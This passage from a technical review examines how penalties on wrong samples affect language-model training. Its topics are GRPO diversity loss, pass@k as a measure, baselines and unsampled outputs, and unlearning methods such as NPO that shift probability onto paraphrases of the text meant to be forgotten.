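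RRV and colleagues instead change the model before reinforcement learning begins. A penalty on one of several equally likely continuations mainly raises the probability of the others, so they want the model to start with several good ones. They prompted it to solve school mathematics questions using strategies described by the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backward. They then fine-tuned the model on up to 64 different correct solutions per question.

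The variety of solutions mattered more than the number of questions. Training on 463 questions with 16 solutions each gave better results after reinforcement learning than training on 7,408 questions with one solution each. Adding more solutions that used different strategies but reached wrong answers made the results worse. The probability freed by a penalty therefore helps only if the likely alternatives are good.

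Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that correct responses sometimes gained very little probability during GRPO training, or lost some, because penalties on similar wrong responses also pushed their probability down. This resembles likelihood displacement in DPO. Their method weakens the penalties on the tokens in wrong responses that contribute most to this effect. It improved mathematics scores in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

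*Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts penalties according to the wrong answers in each group. If all the wrong responses give the same answer, the method strengthens their penalties. Otherwise, it redistributes the penalties according to how rare each error is. In the paper's experiments, training worked better when the wrong answers were more varied. The model probably gives a high probability to an error that appears in every wrong response, so a stronger penalty there should help spread that probability to other outputs.

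### How much diversity reinforcement learning removes

The next table compares models before reinforcement learning, after ordinary GRPO and after training with one of these remedies. The scores are average percentages over five or six mathematics benchmarks. *SPS* used 128 samples per problem, RRV and colleagues used 64, and Wang and colleagues used 16 or 256, depending on the benchmark. The *SPS* scores are for its runs with 3,000 training problems, and the remedy from RRV and colleagues uses 16 solutions per question.

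| Source | Model | Before | GRPO | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPS* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.0 | 36.7 | 42.0 |
| *SPS* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.7 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 77.0 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55.1 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| RRV and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 |

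GRPO's effect ranges from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 11, so penalizing wrong samples does not always cause collapse. The large gain probably reflects a low baseline measurement. On AIME 2024, *SPS* reports a pass@128 of 43.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, while Wang and colleagues measured a pass@256 of 73.3% for the same model. Doubling the attempts is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Some of GRPO's gain in *SPS* may come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

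Each remedy scored higher than GRPO in these comparisons, but not in every setting the papers tested. With 5,000 training problems, the *SPS* method averaged 48.7% on the 7-billion-parameter model, below GRPO's 50.7%. RRV and colleagues saw no benefit from two, four or eight solutions per question.

Neither *SPS* nor RRV and colleagues trained with penalties alone, so their results can't separate the effect of penalties from that of rewards. Wang and colleagues tested a method, based on Zhu and colleagues' work, that they describe as changing the weight of wrong samples. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it scored 77.4%, slightly above both GRPO and the original model. This somewhat supports the claim that emphasizing penalties preserves diversity.

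All the penalties-only experiments described here used Qwen models or DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is built on a Qwen model. Zhu and colleagues list their reliance on Qwen as a limitation because these models are unusually strong at mathematics for their size. Penalties might work less well in a model that has fewer good alternatives to receive the freed probability. The Llama results show that GRPO can greatly reduce pass@k outside the Qwen family, but GRPO also rewards correct responses, so these results don't isolate the effect of penalties.

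The loss of diversity can also spread between questions. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base made their answers less varied, especially on questions the models had not solved. In GRPO, a question without any correct samples produces no update, so the loss of diversity on such questions probably comes from updates on other questions, which change the same parameters.

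### Penalties on samples from another model

Penalties are more dangerous when the samples come from an older model or another source. Suppose the sampling model gives output i a probability of q(i), the current model gives it p(i), and training penalizes every sample equally. With free logits, the average change in the output's logit is:

Δz(i) = η|A| × (p(i) − q(i))

If the model trains on its own current samples, p and q are equal and the average change is zero. If they differ, training pushes up every output that is more likely under the current model than under the sampling model. This widens the difference between the models, so the next push is stronger.

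When the samples come from an earlier version of the model, rewarding them all equally tends to correct the drift that equal penalties would amplify. The rewards pull the current model back towards the earlier one, and the pull weakens as the two become more similar.

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal and colleagues (2025) proved that off-policy training improves the model as long as the baseline stays below the average reward, which gives rewards more weight than penalties. They concluded that on-policy training can safely use both rewards and penalties, while off-policy training should rely more on rewards. They tested this in a simple simulated choice problem and by fine-tuning language models on reasoning tasks.

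This helps explain why penalties can work well in Zhu and colleagues' experiments but cause severe squeezing in DPO. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which is only partly on-policy, lies between these cases. Tang and colleagues, for example, split each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 32, so most updates used samples from a slightly older version of the model. These older samples may have contributed to their worse results with penalties alone.

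### What pass@k measures

Most of the evidence in this debate relies on pass@k, which is only an indirect measure of diversity. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For a given k, this depends only on s, the total probability of correct responses, so it doesn't show whether the model has one way of solving the problem or twenty, or how it divides the remaining probability among wrong responses.

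Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics, one with GRPO and the other by fine-tuning on the shortest correct response from each group of eight. Both had a pass@32 of about 97%, but GRPO lowered the average number of different answers per problem by 1.3, while fine-tuning raised it by about 0.6.

Part of that gap arose because GRPO made the model more accurate, which left fewer wrong answers to count. But the share of distinct three-word sequences among the correct responses was also 15% lower after GRPO, and it remained lower when Rath and colleagues cut the responses to the same length.

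In this comparison, entropy rose after fine-tuning on only correct responses and fell under GRPO, which included penalties. This also complicates the view that rewards narrow a model's answers while penalties keep them varied. However, the fine-tuned model was slightly less accurate than the original, so some of its added variety may have come from worse answers.

A stable pass@256 is also weak evidence about very rare answers, because an answer needs a probability of about 0.27% to have an even chance of appearing in 256 samples. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.01% to 1%, pass@256 for that problem rises from 2.5% to 92%, although the original model could already produce the answer. Likewise, pass@256 can fall even when the model can still produce the answer.

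Lucky guesses can also raise pass@256. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one about 23% of the time. A model that spreads its wrong answers over more numbers can therefore improve its score without reasoning any better.

Pass@k is even less informative about unseen bad outputs, because it scores all wrong responses the same. It would not change if penalties moved probability from a harmless wrong number to an insult.

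## How sample size and baseline affect outputs missing from the batch

A training step usually averages the updates from a batch of samples. Each sample slightly changes the probability of every output missing from the batch, and these changes can add up or cancel. The net change depends on the number of samples and the baseline subtracted from their rewards.

### Why equal penalties cancel on average

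Suppose a model makes a single choice with free logits, and training applies the same penalty to whatever it samples. By the one-step formula, an unsampled output i changes in proportion to p(i) + p(a) − S, where a is the sampled output. The model samples a with probability p(a), so the average of p(a) over many samples is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is S. The expected change in every output is then zero, because the average gain when the model misses i exactly offsets the loss when it samples i. The average gain in the updates that miss i is:

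η|A| × p(i)² × (1 + S − 2p(i)) / (1 − p(i))

In the weather example, "purple" has a probability of 1%, and η|A| is 0.1. The model samples a different output 99 times out of 100, and the probability of "purple" then rises by 0.00145 percentage points on average. The other time, the model samples "purple" and that probability falls by 0.144 points, which cancels the gains.

If training ends before the model samples a rare output, the output avoids that loss, but its average gain is still small. An output with probability p has an even chance of staying unsampled for about 0.7/p samples. When η|A| is 0.1 and the other probabilities stay roughly the same, the average gains over that period raise p by at most about 15%, however small p is. Single updates can change a probability by far more than the average update does. A penalty on "sunny" raises the probability of "purple" by 1.5% of its value,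 and one on "foggy" lowers it by 3.6%.

### How a baseline changes single updates

Raising the baseline by a fixed amount adds the same penalty to every sample, so the cancellation also explains why a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. The baseline does affect how an output's probability changes between the times it is sampled. When the baseline is low, most samples are rewarded and the outputs they miss lose a little probability on average, while a high baseline means most samples are penalized and the missed outputs gain a little.

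Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that this can determine what a model finally learns. They call a learner committal if it tends to reinforce the action it just took, and non-committal if it tends to make that action less likely. Their main example has three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and starting probabilities of 0.6%, 12% and 88%, respectively.

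One experiment compared the baseline that makes the updates least noisy with baselines 0.5 below and 0.5 above it. The lower and higher baselines produce equally noisy updates, so noise can't explain any difference between their results. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best action, while all 15 with the higher one reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. Some runs with the baseline that minimizes noise also failed to reach the best action, but all runs reached it when the baseline was the model's current average reward.

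These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update to the sampled action's logit by that action's probability, so the logits of rare actions move much further. With two actions, rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the step size. Chung and colleagues prove that such a learner can choose the worse action forever. They also saw committal and non-committal behavior with the ordinary policy gradient, but their proof of permanent failure doesn't apply to it.

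A higher baseline can slow learning. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) gave the best of ten actions a starting probability of 2% or 3%. They found that the ordinary policy gradient learned more slowly with an average-reward baseline than with none. Early in training, the model mostly chose a mediocre action, so the baseline was close to that action's reward. When the model did sample the best action, subtracting the baseline left only a small advantage, so the action's probability rose less than it would have without a baseline.

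### When the cancellation fails

A baseline that depends on the sampled action can change the probabilities a model ends up with after training. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an online essay, Turner and Einhorn consider a model that completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. Under the usual rule, the probability of "wedding" approaches 100%. They replace the baseline with the reward the model expects for the chosen word, so each word stops receiving updates once its reward is predictable. "Wedding" then settles at a little over 60%. They blame the original collapse on a baseline that swings between the two rewards, but commenters dispute this. A fixed baseline would also drive "wedding" towards 100%, since it earns more.

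Han and Hu point out that capping importance-sampling ratios also breaks the cancellation. Suppose the older model that generated the samples gives two outputs probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the current model gives each 50%. The correct ratios are 0.56 and 5. If training caps the ratio at 2, an equal penalty on every sample lowers the first output's logit by 0.15 × η|A| on average and raises the second's by the same amount, so the penalties favor the output that the older model rarely produced.

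Han and Hu propose a correction called score centering, which subtracts the average of the weighted gradient. They show that a group-mean baseline makes the correction unnecessary if training applies one ratio to each whole response. If each token has its own ratio, as in GRPO, the group mean alone generally leaves a bias.

### What GRPO does to unsampled outputs

The logit of an unsampled output moves by −η × p(i) times the average advantage. GRPO's baseline is the mean reward of the group, so the average advantage is zero and the logit doesn't move. The output's probability can still change, because changes in the sampled outputs' logits can change the softmax denominator.

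All unsampled outputs therefore grow or shrink by the same factor. If a share c of the samples earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and training uses the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the change is:

Δ log p(i) = η × c × (1 − c) × (average p of wrong samples − average p of correct samples)

Unsampled outputs gain probability if the wrong samples were more probable, on average, than the correct ones. Suppose the weather model gives eight answers: five are "sunny", which is wrong, and three are "rainy", which is correct. With η = 0.1, the probabilities of "foggy" and "purple" both grow by about 0.7%. If "sunny" is correct and "rainy" is wrong, the probabilities of "foggy" and "purple" both shrink by about 0.7%. These changes don't depend on whether "foggy" or "purple" is a good answer.

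This result assumes free logits and applies at positions that the whole group shares, such as the first token. At later positions, the responses that reach a particular context may all be wrong. Their advantages are then all negative, and the probabilities of unsampled tokens in that context change as they do under single penalties.

GRPO makes no update when every sample in a group is equally bad. A fixed baseline above the samples' reward would penalize them all and raise the logit of every unsampled output, which could make an undiscovered correct answer more likely.

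*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) demonstrates the consequence with a task where a model must find a three-color passcode. When the passcode was green-blue-red, the model succeeded on 60% of its samples before training, and GRPO with groups of 16 raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the passcode was red-red-green, groups of 256 contained no successes, and the success rate stayed at zero. The model learned nothing from these failures under GRPO, whereas a person who wrote down failed combinations would soon have found the code.

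### BroRL's theorem about unsampled outputs

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, argue that training should use hundreds of samples per prompt, because unsampled outputs can otherwise work against it. Their theorem concerns Q, the total probability of all correct tokens. Correct samples earn a reward R₊, which is at least zero, and wrong ones earn R₋, which is at most zero. For N samples, one step changes Q by:

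ΔQ = (η/N) × [(R₊ − M) × (1 − Q) × C₂ + (M − R₋) × Q × W₂ + M × (Q × U₋ − (1 − Q) × U₊)]

M is the sum of each sampled token's probability times its reward. It is positive when the correct tokens in the batch outweigh the wrong ones. C₂ and W₂ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct and sampled wrong tokens. U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the unsampled correct and unsampled wrong tokens.

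The first term comes from rewarding the sampled correct tokens, which moves probability to them from the wrong tokens. The second comes from penalizing the sampled wrong tokens, which moves some of their probability to the correct ones. Neither term can be negative, because M always lies between R₋ and R₊.

The third term comes from the unsampled tokens and can be positive or negative. In a mostly bad batch, M is negative and the step raises all the unsampled logits, most of all those of the most likely tokens. This helps if some unsampled correct tokens have high probability, and hurts if a likely mistake is missing from the batch.

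Suppose that in the weather example "rainy" and "purple" are correct, "sunny" and "foggy" are wrong, and the rewards are 1 and −1. If the only sample is "sunny", the second term is +0.045 and the third is +0.036, so Q rises. If the only sample is "foggy", the second term is only +0.002 and the third is −0.004. Q falls because of the squeezing effect, since most of the benefit of penalizing "foggy" goes to "sunny", the more likely mistake.

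A token with probability p contributes p² to the unsampled sums only if all N samples miss it, so its expected contribution is p²(1 − p)ᴺ. For a token with probability 1%, raising N from 16 to 512 makes this about 150 times smaller. For a token with probability one in a million, the same increase changes almost nothing, but the contribution is already tiny because p is squared. The third term therefore shrinks as N grows, and the theorem then guarantees that Q does not fall.

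In the theorem, Liu and colleagues differentiate p(a) instead of the usual log p(a), which weakens the update for rare samples. With the standard update, the unsampled term has the same form, but the average advantage replaces M and the factor 1/N disappears. A group-mean baseline makes the average advantage zero, so it removes the term at any sample size, at least where the whole group shares a context. BroRL's training also subtracts the group mean, so its benefits probably have other causes as well.

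### Simulation and training with more samples

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated choice among 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. They ran 1,000 updates with 4 to 51,200 samples each. Larger batches raised the total probability of correct tokens faster. Some correct tokens lost probability with small batches, but every correct token gained probability with the largest.

They then continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 samples per prompt. The table compares further training with 16 and 512 samples per prompt. Scores are average percentages on math problems, programming problems and Reasoning Gym puzzles.

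| Samples per prompt | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 134 | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

With 512 samples, the model improved more in slightly less time, although the differences are only about one point. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unsampled outputs. Larger groups are less often entirely right or entirely wrong, so training could use 62% of the samples instead of 41%. Generating many responses to the same prompt was also about twice as fast, and the larger batches used a higher learning rate. Liu and colleagues did not test sizes between 16 and 512.

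### A rising total can hide falling parts

The theorem guarantees only that the total probability of correct outputs won't fall. Even when that total grows, an individual correct output can lose probability and an individual wrong output can gain it.

*F-GRPO* examines the first case by rerunning the simulation with 128,000 tokens and tracking how much of their starting probability the correct tokens kept. The total probability of correct tokens rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a few of them while the others lost most of theirs. Very small groups mostly avoided this because they changed the probabilities little, and very large groups because they sampled nearly every correct token. Preserving almost all of the starting probability took 131,072 samples per update, which is more than the number of tokens.

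The paper also calculates how often a group contains both right and wrong answers, and so produces an update, but misses a rare kind of correct answer. If half of all samples are correct and 1% are of the rare kind, this happens in 49% of groups of two, 92% of groups of eight, 72% of groups of 32 and 0.6% of groups of 512.

GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B followed a similar pattern. The last column of the table shows how much the negative log-likelihood increased for a fixed set of correct responses that were rare before training. A higher number means these responses became less likely.

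| Group size | pass@1 | pass@256 | Increase for rare correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

Rare correct responses became less likely at every group size, most of all at 8 and 16. The algebra for GRPO suggests one reason. When the correct samples are more likely than the wrong ones, every unsampled output becomes less likely, even if it is correct.

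*F-GRPO* proposes weakening the updates from groups in which most answers are correct. This raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% with groups of eight. But lowering the learning rate instead raised it to 69.2%, so smaller updates may account for most of the gain.

### A rare bad output under the exact gradient

A bad output can gain probability even if the model takes infinitely many samples. Suppose the model has twelve possible outputs. One bad output has a 50% probability, another has 0.1%, and ten good outputs have 4.99% each. Bad outputs get a reward of −1 and good ones get 0, so the average reward is −0.501.

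With infinitely many samples, the update equals the exact gradient, which moves each logit by η × p(i) × (reward − average reward). The change in an output's log-probability is its logit change minus the weighted average of all the logit changes (−0.112η here).

| Output | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common bad output | 50% | −0.2495η | −0.137η |
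| Rare bad output | 0.1% | −0.0005η | +0.112η |
| Each good output | 4.99% | +0.0250η | +0.137η |

The rare bad output's probability rises at about four-fifths of the rate of the good ones. The gradient lowers its logit only slightly, because the change is proportional to its probability. The common bad output frees far more probability as it falls than this change removes. A good output that also started at 0.1% would rise by 0.113η, so the reward makes almost no difference to an output this rare.

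The total probability of bad outputs still falls, as BroRL's theorem requires. The common bad output loses about 6.9η percentage points, and the rare one gains about 0.01η.

If training continues with η = 0.1, the probability of the rare bad output rises for about 115 steps and peaks at roughly 0.145%. By then, the common bad output has fallen to about 10%, close to the probability of each good output. After that, the growth of the good outputs pushes the rare bad one down, and it returns to 0.1% after about 1,700 steps.

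An even rarer bad output takes longer to fall. One that starts with a probability of one in a billion would peak at nearly 1.5 in a billion and return to its starting value only after about 19,000 steps. Its own penalty would contribute almost nothing to the decline.

Larger batches make each update closer to the exact gradient, so they don't prevent the initial rise. They do make the rare output's own penalty appear in more updates, and make it smaller in each one. An output with a probability of 0.1% has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a batch of 16 and a 40% chance of appearing in a batch of 512. Osband shows that the noise from such rare penalties disappears as the batch grows.

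Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove that the exact gradient can also lower the probability of the best output when that output is rare. They link this to a "gravity well" that draws training towards actions that are already likely. For example, suppose the best action has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a second has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 70%, and a third has a reward of 0 and a probability of 29%. The first step lowers the best action's log-probability by 0.07η, because the second action gains so much probability.

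### What convergence theorems guarantee

In simple problems, the policy gradient eventually finds the best output. Mei and colleagues studied a model with free logits that chooses one action at a time from a finite set and receives a noisy reward. They proved that if the learning rate is constant and small enough, the probability of the best action approaches 100%. The probability of every other action therefore approaches zero, however much it rose earlier in training.

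The proof requires the model to keep exploring. As an action's probability approaches 100%, the updates that favor it shrink, so the chance of choosing something else falls no faster than about 1/t after t steps. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the model keeps trying other actions. If that chance fell like 1/t², the sum would be finite, and the model might eventually stop trying other actions. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) calls the speed of this fall the committal rate. It shows that the natural policy gradient also reaches the best action if it uses the average reward as a baseline.

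*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result for the ordinary policy gradient to any constant learning rate. According to *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Mei and colleagues' bound on how much reward the model loses while learning contains a small error, and the corrected bound will probably be somewhat weaker. Convergence to the best action doesn't depend on that bound.

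These theorems provide little reassurance about a finite training run. Mei and colleagues prove that a bad starting point can keep the model near a poor choice for a time inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. *Small steps no more* reports ten runs at each learning rate, each lasting a million steps, on a problem with only four actions. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two lower rates, but one run was still far from the best action at a rate of 100, and three were at a rate of 1,000.

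The learning rate in Mei and colleagues' original proof is also impractically small for a language model. It is proportional to the square of the smallest difference between two actions' average rewards, and it shrinks as the number of actions grows. If 50,000 tokens all had different average rewards between −1 and 1, the rate would have to be below 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Both proofs also assume that no two actions have the same average reward, but a checker that returns only "right" or "wrong" gives thousands of responses the same score. Mei and colleagues expect the model to settle on one of the equally good actions in that case. They show that, under the average update, the gap in probability between two tied best actions keeps growing in favor of the more likely one. A rare correct answer could therefore disappear even though training works as intended.

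## Paraphrases that gain when a text is unlearned

Unlearning shows the effect of penalties most directly, because the simplest methods lower the probability of chosen texts without specifying what the model should write instead. Ideally, the unlearned model would match one trained without those texts. Retraining a large model to check this is too expensive, but researchers can retrain on small benchmarks for comparison. TOFU, a common benchmark, contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, whom a model can't have encountered anywhere else. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

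### How hard gradient ascent and NPO push

Gradient ascent keeps penalizing every text in the forget set at full strength, however unlikely the text has become.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which dates from 2024, resembles DPO without the preferred response. Its loss is:

(2/β) × log(1 + (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

Here π_ref is the model from before unlearning. The loss can't fall below zero, so there is less and less to gain from suppressing a text further. *CALIBURN* (2026) gives the weight that NPO applies to the gradient-ascent update:

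w = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.67 when the text is a thousand times less likely than at the start, and 0.22 when it is a billion times less likely. With β = 1, it is only 0.002 after a thousandfold drop. NPO is therefore gentler than gradient ascent, to a degree that depends on β.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) compared the damage that unlearning methods cause when they remove hazardous biological knowledge. Gradient ascent reduced the readability score for answers the model should have kept from 5.53 to 0.00, and NPO reduced it to 1.71.

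### Tracking the likely alternatives

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found that NPO often removed a text's wording but not its content, which they call spurious unlearning. In one TOFU answer, the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." After gradient ascent, the model instead responded to a question about another author's parents by repeating the word "always" over and over.

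To check whether such paraphrases were typical, Li and colleagues collected alternative answers from the original model with beam search, which looks for highly probable responses. They split the answers by probability into the top 20%, middle 40% and bottom 40%, and used another language model to rate how close each was in meaning to the original text. The top group was the closest. The NPO model's answers were almost as close, and much closer than those of a model retrained without the texts.

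They then followed the probability of each group during unlearning. With both methods, the top group gained probability at first, while the target text lost it. The gain lasted with NPO, but with gradient ascent, further updates damaged the model until these answers became less likely too.

Beam search returns only fairly probable responses, so even the bottom group is more probable than almost anything else the model could write. The experiment therefore shows which of the likely alternatives gained probability, but little about what happened to rare responses.

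### Why the fact can outlast the wording

Li and colleagues attribute the shift toward paraphrases to the squeezing effect, but that can't be the whole explanation. A memorized text starts out as the model's most likely answer, and penalizing the most likely token raises the probability of all the others. Squeezing can set in later, once the penalized tokens have become unlikely.

The token-level algebra also suggests why "English" survived. Training penalizes that word after the original wording, and the penalty carries over to "She mainly writes in" only to the extent that the network treats the two contexts alike.

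Penalties also barely affect tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. If each logit can change independently and a single alternative holds all the remaining probability, a penalty lowers the log-probability of a token with 90% probability a hundred times as fast as that of a token with 99% probability. If the model gives the fact's tokens higher probability than the phrasing around them, the phrasing will change first. Shared parameters could weaken or reverse this pattern in a real network.

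### The probability seesaw

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning on KnowUnDo, a dataset of simulated private information, and described a two-stage "probability seesaw". When several tokens are likely at the start, as in Llama-2-7B-chat, suppressing the top token first makes the second-ranked one the most likely, and this token may reveal the same information. Continued suppression then lowers the probability of each likely token in turn and spreads it over random ones. Gemma-2-2B-it had a single dominant token, and suppressing it spread the probability over random tokens straight away.

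The free-logit formula reproduces the difference between distributions with one peak and those with several. Suppose the target token has 60% of the probability, a runner-up has 39%, and a thousand other tokens share the remaining 1%. By the time penalties have pushed the target down to 1%, the runner-up has more than 96%. If the target instead starts at 99% and the thousand other tokens share the rest equally, each has about 0.1% when the target reaches 1%.

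The runner-up's later collapse must come from shared parameters, because under the formula it would keep gaining probability if each logit could change independently. For example, unlearning other texts in the forget set may penalize the same words in similar contexts.

Xu and colleagues inferred the two stages from different models. In their NPO model, the runner-up became most likely, and in their gradient-ascent model, probability spread over random tokens. They also trained both models on a retain set and updated only selected parameters. But the order they propose fits what Li and colleagues saw during gradient ascent, where paraphrases first gained probability and then lost it.

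The stage a model reaches seems to depend on the strength and duration of training, as well as on the method. NPO can also destroy a model's fluency. In *ReLearn*, one version of NPO fine-tuned the model on the retain set to protect other knowledge. It removed the target information from 99% of answers, but their fluency was only 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 5. Another version, which kept the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones, had a fluency of 4.65 but removed the information from only 82% of answers.

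Gradient ascent can also stop well before the model collapses. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-2-7B on TOFU in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, and the exact memorization score fell only from 0.999 to 0.92, while a retrained model scored 0.67.

### Why tests of the exact text miss the shift

Many tests measure how likely the model is to produce the original answer, or how many words its new answer shares with the original. Unlearning lowers that likelihood by design, and paraphrasing reduces the word overlap without removing any information. In the Hsiao Yun-Hwa example, the probability score fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping word sequences, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Another NPO answer gave the exact title of an invented book the model was supposed to forget, yet the probability score was 0.17 and the ROUGE-L score was 0.36.

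The nonsensical answer that repeated "always" scored zero on both tests, a perfect score that implies the model had forgotten completely. Perplexity doesn't detect this failure either, because it is low for predictable text, and repetition is very predictable. In one *ReLearn* test, gradient ascent reduced the perplexity of the model's answers from 8.60 to 1.33, which would normally count as an improvement.

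Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most likely next token and so shows only one answer per question. A paraphrase that the model would give a third of the time could go unnoticed. *Leak@$k$* (2025) argues that unlearned models still reveal what they were meant to forget when they sample their answers at random.

Rewording the question can also bring back unlearned information. *TULIP* (2026) found that the forgetting scores of NPO and a simplified variant dropped sharply on rephrased TOFU questions. This result involves new prompts rather than new answers, but it also suggests that the penalties are tied to particular wordings. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey focused on gradient-based methods, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that none of the methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the texts.

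### Penalizing what the model now believes

Li and colleagues try to block the shift by also penalizing answers to which the model assigns high probability, which they call the model's beliefs. The token-level version, BS-T, divides the penalty at each position between the token in the forget text and the model's current top 5 to 50 tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. The other version, BS-S, samples up to five high-confidence answers to each question and adds them to the forget set.

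The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU. Each score combines forgetting with preserved ability, and higher is better. All the unlearning methods also included training on a retain set.

| Method | 10% removed | 5% removed | 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| BS-T | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BS-S | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Retrained model | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

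BS-S did best among these unlearning methods, but much of its lead over NPO came from preserving other abilities. With 5% removed, BS-S scored 0.53 for forgetting and 0.70 for preserved ability, compared with 0.49 and 0.57 for NPO. Results on hazardous biology questions were similar. NPO reduced accuracy from 64% to 27% and BS-S to 26%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. But accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 58% to 44% with NPO and only to 54% with BS-S.

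Tracking the probabilities again gives more direct evidence. With both new methods, the target text and its likely alternatives lost probability together throughout training. Li and colleagues also report better similarity ratings from the judge model, but these are hard to interpret because the instructions they printed define a rating of 5 as both success and identical meaning, which are opposites when the aim is to forget.

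It is less clear why BS-T works. Penalizing every output in proportion to its own probability changes nothing when logits are free, as the previous section showed for sampled outputs. So if the model's top tokens hold nearly all the probability, the part of the penalty that BS-T assigns to them cancels out. The update is then ordinary gradient ascent with a smaller step, and the runner-up still gains. BS-T can lower the runner-up's logit only where the top tokens hold a small enough share of the probability, or where shared parameters spread the penalty further. The same reasoning applies to BS-S, except that it favors confident answers and so penalizes them more than in proportion to their probability, which does move probability towards less likely answers.

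Since the target and its paraphrases both became less likely, other answers must have gained probability. The examples suggest that some of these were fluent but false and others incoherent. Asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the BS-T model incorrectly named a Taiwanese dialect, while the BS-S model produced a long sentence that broke down into strings such as "the-force-is-with-hers-win". Both models still answered that another author's books were available in many languages, which was part of what they were supposed to forget.

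### Choosing where the probability should go

Other methods control where the freed probability goes. Zhai and colleagues agree that penalties can shift probability to a synonym and leave the model as confident as before. Their method finds the first three tokens of each sensitive passage and pulls the 5,000 highest logits at those positions towards a common value, so that no runner-up becomes the new top choice. They tested it on TOFU with 5% of the data removed, measuring forgetting by a statistical test of how closely the outputs match those of a retrained model. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 0.92, compared with 0.63 for NPO, and preserved slightly more of the model's ability.

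Adjusting only the top token reduced the score for preserved ability to about 0.0001. The paper attributes this to a shift toward synonyms, but the score doesn't measure which tokens gained probability.

*ReLearn* uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of penalties. Another language model writes vague but relevant answers to the sensitive questions, and the model learns to give those answers instead. On KnowUnDo, this removed the target information from 88% of answers and kept fluency at 4.94. The model also retained 74% of the knowledge it was meant to keep, while the best comparable NPO version retained 45%.

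However, suppressing more paraphrases isn't always better. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* that texts the model should keep may also support an answer in the forget set. For example, a model that had never read about Hsiao Yun-Hwa might still guess "English". Li and colleagues' comparison with a retrained model shows that such guesses don't explain all the similarity, but we can't tell from a single answer whether the model guessed or remembered it.

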